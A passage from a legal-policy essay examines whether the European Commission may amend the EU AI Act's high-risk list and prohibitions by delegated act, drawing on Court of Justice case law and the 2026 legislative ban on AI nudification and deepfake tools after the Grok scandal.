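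There is also some support for an earlier start. The preamble to the Omnibus explains the delay by the lack of standards and national authorities. That is a reason to postpone companies' duties, but not changes to the list. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission gave the new start date for the high-risk rules but also wrote, in the present tense, that it "is also empowered" to add use cases. It did not address the conflict directly.

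Whether the Commission can amend the list in early 2027 or has to wait makes little difference to people affected by AI before December 2027, because a new entry would impose no high-risk duties until then. It matters more to providers, who could prepare for new and existing entries together if the Commission amended the list early. If the Commission has to wait, the first additions will come after providers have built their compliance systems around the current list.

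### Delegated acts that reduce duties

The Digital Omnibus also gave the Commission a delegated power, in Article 2(13), that it can use only to lighten the rules. It covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, but not the uses in Annex III. Where EU product law already provides equal or better protection, the Commission can limit the matching duties under the AI Act, including those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection.

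If medical device law already required equally good risk management, for example, the Commission could exempt manufacturers from the AI Act's version. This would reduce duplicated paperwork. The danger is that two requirements can look equivalent when only one addresses a problem specific to AI, such as a diagnostic model that works less well for groups of patients missing from its training data.

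The Commission must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027. The provision is in a part of the AI Act that already applies, so the timing doubt over Article 7 does not affect it. Parliament and Council set a deadline for reducing duties on products but none for adding uses to Annex III. The first delegated acts to change what the high-risk rules require may well loosen them, which matters for groups that want more delegation to strengthen the Act.

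## Adding to the list of prohibitions

The Commission could make tenant screening high-risk by delegated act, but banning it would require a law that the Commission proposes and both Parliament and the Council approve. Defenders of this rule argue that a ban is an essential element of the law because it involves a basic political choice. A ban means deciding that no safeguards would make a product acceptable, and it can restrict both a company's freedom to do business and what people may create or publish.

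This is a good argument for requiring legislation for many bans, but it does not prove that every ban needs it. Other EU laws let the Commission ban chemicals and even bring drugs under criminal law.

### The ruling on border patrols

The leading case on essential elements is the Court of Justice's *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (C-355/10, 2012). The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border control, allowed additional surveillance measures under an older procedure that, like delegated acts, could change only non-essential elements. In 2010, the Council used this procedure to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules allowed guards to board and search ships, seize them, and hand over the people on board to a non-EU country. Parliament did not veto the rules but then asked the Court to annul them.

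The Court did so for two reasons. Deciding what border guards may do to people requires weighing conflicting interests, which is a political choice. Powers to stop people and seize ships can also interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature has to decide on them. The Court added that the legislature cannot alone decide what is essential, because judges must be able to review the question using objective factors. Parliament and the Council therefore could not make a Commission power to amend Article 5 lawful just by calling the bans non-essential.

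In *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (2012), lawyers for the Council of the European Union concluded that the more a measure affects fundamental rights, the stronger the case for leaving it to the legislature. By that standard, most AI bans seem to be essential matters for the legislature to decide. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, for example, describes the nudification ban as a justified interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

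But the Borders Code had no rules on what guards could do to the people they caught, so the Council was making those choices from scratch. The ruling leaves more room for a power whose limits the legislature has already set. A stricter reading, in an EU Law Live commentary, is that a matter is essential whenever it requires political choices. Taken literally, that would also threaten the Commission's existing power over Annex III, since comparing the harm of losing a flat with the harm of failing an exam is more a political choice than a technical one.

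Later cases fit the more permissive reading better. *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU* (Chamon, 2018) discusses two of them. In *Dyson*, the Court held that vacuum cleaner labels had to reflect energy consumption in normal use, so the Commission could not base them on tests with an empty dust container. In *DK Recycling*, it held that the Commission could not have given struggling firms extra free emission allowances, because that would have undermined the legislature's aim of undistorted competition. In both cases, the Court asked whether the Commission's rules were compatible with a choice the legislature had already made.

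### Bans in other EU laws

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, the Commission can restrict or ban a substance that poses an unacceptable risk to health or the environment. REACH is an imperfect precedent because it uses the same older procedure as the border rules instead of delegated acts. Under that procedure, a committee of member states votes before Parliament and Council can object. But the procedure is also limited to non-essential elements, so a product ban is not automatically essential.

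REACH also shows that new restrictions can take years to adopt. In January 2019, the EU's chemicals agency proposed restricting microplastics that manufacturers add to products such as cosmetics and loose glitter. The Commission adopted the restriction in September 2023, more than four and a half years later.

The best precedent for a power to add prohibitions to Article 5 is Directive 2017/2103, on new psychoactive substances. It lets the Commission add a substance to the EU's legal definition of a drug by delegated act, after which member states must criminalise trafficking in it. A prison sentence interferes with a person's rights far more than a product ban does. However, the legislature had already decided that drug trafficking is a crime and set minimum levels for the maximum penalties. The Commission decides only whether a new substance is dangerous and widespread enough to belong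 on the list, based on a scientific risk assessment. The directive doesn't prove that such a delegation is lawful, because the legislature can misjudge what it may delegate.

By contrast, only legislation can change the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's blacklist of sales practices that are always illegal, such as falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness. The blacklist resembles Article 5 more than the chemicals and drugs lists do, because it concerns how companies treat people. The legislature has extended it only twice since 2005, in 2019 and 2024.

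A rigid blacklist does less harm in consumer law because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans unfair practices in general. Authorities and courts can therefore act against a new practice before anyone adds it to the list. Article 5 of the AI Act has no such general ban, so gaps in it are more serious.

### Whether a narrow power would be lawful

The EU treaties bar the delegation of a law's essential elements and require any delegated power to be precisely defined. A power to ban any AI practice that contradicts EU values would probably break both rules, because the Commission would be deciding which values matter most and how far to restrict other rights to protect them.

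A power modelled on the drugs directive would have a much better chance of being lawful. For example, Parliament and Council could ban AI systems built to commit fraud and define the harm and the exceptions. They could then let the Commission, after an independent assessment, list particular kinds of system that meet the definition, such as voice-cloning tools made for impersonating relatives. This would probably be lawful, although only the Court could settle the question.

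A power narrow enough to be lawful may not cover harms that nobody foresaw. None of the original eight bans concerned sexual images, so a power to add variations on those bans would not have covered nudification apps.

A ban by delegated act would also be easier for companies to challenge. Chamon notes that, since the Lisbon Treaty, companies can challenge some Commission acts directly, as Dyson did, without showing that the act singles them out. This protects companies if the Commission exceeds its powers, but it could leave people who rely on a new ban unsure whether the ban will last.

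### The Commission's test for new bans

The AI Act has no counterpart to Article 7 for the bans, so the European Commission derived its own criteria from the purpose of the Act. A new or emerging practice must be especially harmful and abusive, it must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that Article 5 does not cover, and other EU law must leave a gap. If a practice meets these criteria, the Commission promises only to "consider the need" for a legislative proposal.

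Few ideas come close to meeting this test. One member state suggested a ban on AI systems for developing or distributing malware, but the Commission thought existing cybersecurity and criminal law seemed to cover the risks. It also saw no immediate need to ban emotion recognition in migration, because it lacked evidence that the high-risk duties would fail to protect people. It thought the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities might already cover AI scams that cause significant financial harm. Just over 10% of respondents to its consultation proposed further bans, and most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need for any.

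Intimate deepfakes were the exception. The Commission concluded that the same two bans did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, because such systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. Someone needs only a photograph to make the image, and the person in it may never have used the system. The Commission called this a potential regulatory gap and said it would analyse it further.

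The report is dated 20 May 2026, 13 days after negotiators for Parliament and Council had agreed on the text of a ban to close the gap. The consultation that ended in July 2025 and the incidents recorded up to May 2025 had already drawn attention to sexual deepfakes. According to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026), the review was originally due in August 2025. If the Commission had finished it on time, it could have included a ban in the Digital Omnibus, which it proposed that November.

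### Who introduced the nudification ban

The ban came from national governments and members of Parliament, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Around the start of 2026, users began using Grok to generate sexualised images of real women and children. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* cites an estimate by AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, of at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January 2026. The Commission called the content "clearly illegal" and later opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

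On 15 January, 57 members of Parliament, from the centre right to the far left, urged the Commission to ban nudification apps under the AI Act. Spain made its own proposal that month, according to the Spanish government's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (La Moncloa, 2026). Stieffatre's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI* describes a Council document of 11 February that contained Spanish and French drafts of a ban. Both drafts would have amended Article 5 through the Digital Omnibus, on which Parliament and the Council were still preparing their positions.

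Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*, reported that governments added a ban on sexual deepfakes to the Council's position at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the whole bill. The Council adopted its position on 13 March.

Parliament's Greens/EFA group also claims credit. In *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU*, the group traces Parliament's version to one of its own amendments and says it "had to push hard against Conservatives". On 18 March two committees backed a ban, and the full Parliament followed on 26 March. The Spanish and Green claims can both be true, because the Council and Parliament each added a ban to their own text before negotiating with each other. Spain and France have the earlier dated drafts, but the members' letter shows that the idea was circulating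 in Parliament by mid-January.

### What the ban covers

The new ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for lawful uses such as police investigations and safety testing.

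A provider breaks either ban by selling or launching a system intended to produce such material, like an app advertised for undressing people in photographs. A provider also breaks the ban by selling or launching a system if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible output that users can obtain without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. These measures could include filtering training data, blocking certain prompts and acting on reports of misuse. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough, even if a determined user occasionally gets past them.

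Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends on its own purpose. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary pictures does not break the ban, even if the generator produces a nude image by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. If a teenager at home uses an app to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image, the ban therefore covers the app's provider, while the teenager's conduct falls under other laws, including criminal law.

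Covering foreseeable output was a major political choice. Apart from a French clause on child sexual abuse material, the Spanish and French drafts covered only systems "intended to generate" sexual material, so X could have argued that the rest of the ban did not apply to Grok, a general chatbot. The final wording covers such systems, but it also makes companies responsible for some of what their users do. This may be especially difficult for providers of open-source models, who lose control of a model once people download it. The legislature therefore made the duty to correct later misuse depend partly on how the provider released the system.

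Parliament and Council also had to decide how much nudity to cover. A realistic AI image of a colleague in ordinary swimwear falls outside the ban, however humiliating, because it shows no intimate parts. A realistic nude of a politician is covered, even if its maker calls it satire. Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out during the negotiations that it was unclear how an AI system would check consent. The final law partly addresses this in its preamble, which says that providers of systems intended for such images should have a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

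These choices support the case for legislation, because lawmakers who agreed that nudification apps were harmful could still reasonably disagree about each choice. Even the drafts' basic scope differed. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that only the Council's version covered child sexual abuse material.

### Whether a delegated act would have been faster

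Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, but the ban applied only from 2 December, which gave companies about four months to adapt. The ban entered into force a little over six months after the members' letter of 15 January and began to apply ten and a half months after it.

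For a delegated act on the same subject, the Commission would first have had to draft the text, consult national experts and, under its usual practice, take public comments for four weeks. Three months for these steps would have been quick, given how long the Commission took over its first review. The objection period would then have added three to six months, unless Parliament and the Council had cleared the act early, which is plausible because both wanted a ban.

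The table compares these possibilities with what happened. It also includes a stand-alone bill, assuming the Commission would have needed three months to draft it and Parliament and Council eight months to pass it, about as long as the Omnibus took. All dates except those for the Omnibus are rough estimates.

| Route, starting on 15 January 2026 | Entry into force |
|---|---|
| Amendment to the Omnibus (actual) | 27 July 2026 |
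| Delegated act, cleared early | May 2026 |
| Delegated act, normal objection period | Late July 2026 |
| Delegated act, extended objection period | Late October 2026 |
| Stand-alone bill | Mid-December 2026 |

Early clearance might have saved two or three months, but this would have mattered to people whose pictures were circulating only if the Commission had also given companies less time to adapt. These estimates may be optimistic, judging by the drugs directive. The Commission adopted a delegated act on two synthetic stimulants, 3-MMC and 3-CMC, in March 2022, but the EU did not publish it until the end of July, and member states had until February 2023 to change their laws. In the Omnibus, Parliament and Council gave the Commission about a year to adopt delegated acts on overlapping product rules.

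The nudification ban was fast largely because a suitable bill, the Omnibus, was already open. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, and Parliament and Council wanted to postpone them in time, so they treated the Omnibus with "utmost priority", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service. The deadline also strengthened the four governments' threat to block the bill. Without the Omnibus, supporters of a ban would have had to persuade the Commission to propose one, and that bill would have had no similar deadline to speed it up. Eight months for a stand-alone bill is therefore optimistic, and the nudification ban is weak evidence that legislation is usually fast enough.

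The claim that the cause was simply popular needs qualifying. Few politicians would defend nudification apps, but Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reported that lawmakers were divided over whether the AI Act needed an explicit ban. Parliament's final vote is weak evidence either way, because members were voting on the whole package, including the delay to the high-risk rules.

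The objection also assumes that the Commission would have used a delegated power promptly. But the Commission had evidence of the problem by mid-2025 and left a ban out of its November proposal, and it still described the gap as "potential" after the legislature had agreed to close it. Its own test might have slowed it down further, since it could have argued that the Digital Services Act and national criminal law already dealt with the images.

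The current rule is harder to defend for less popular bans. A ban on emotion recognition at borders, for example, would probably face resistance from governments that want to use the technology, and could wait years for a suitable bill. A delegated act could get around that resistance, since 20 governments would have to object to stop it. But the Commission would then be overriding elected governments on a question about migrants' rights and border guards' powers, much like the one the Court reserved for the legislature in C-355/10.
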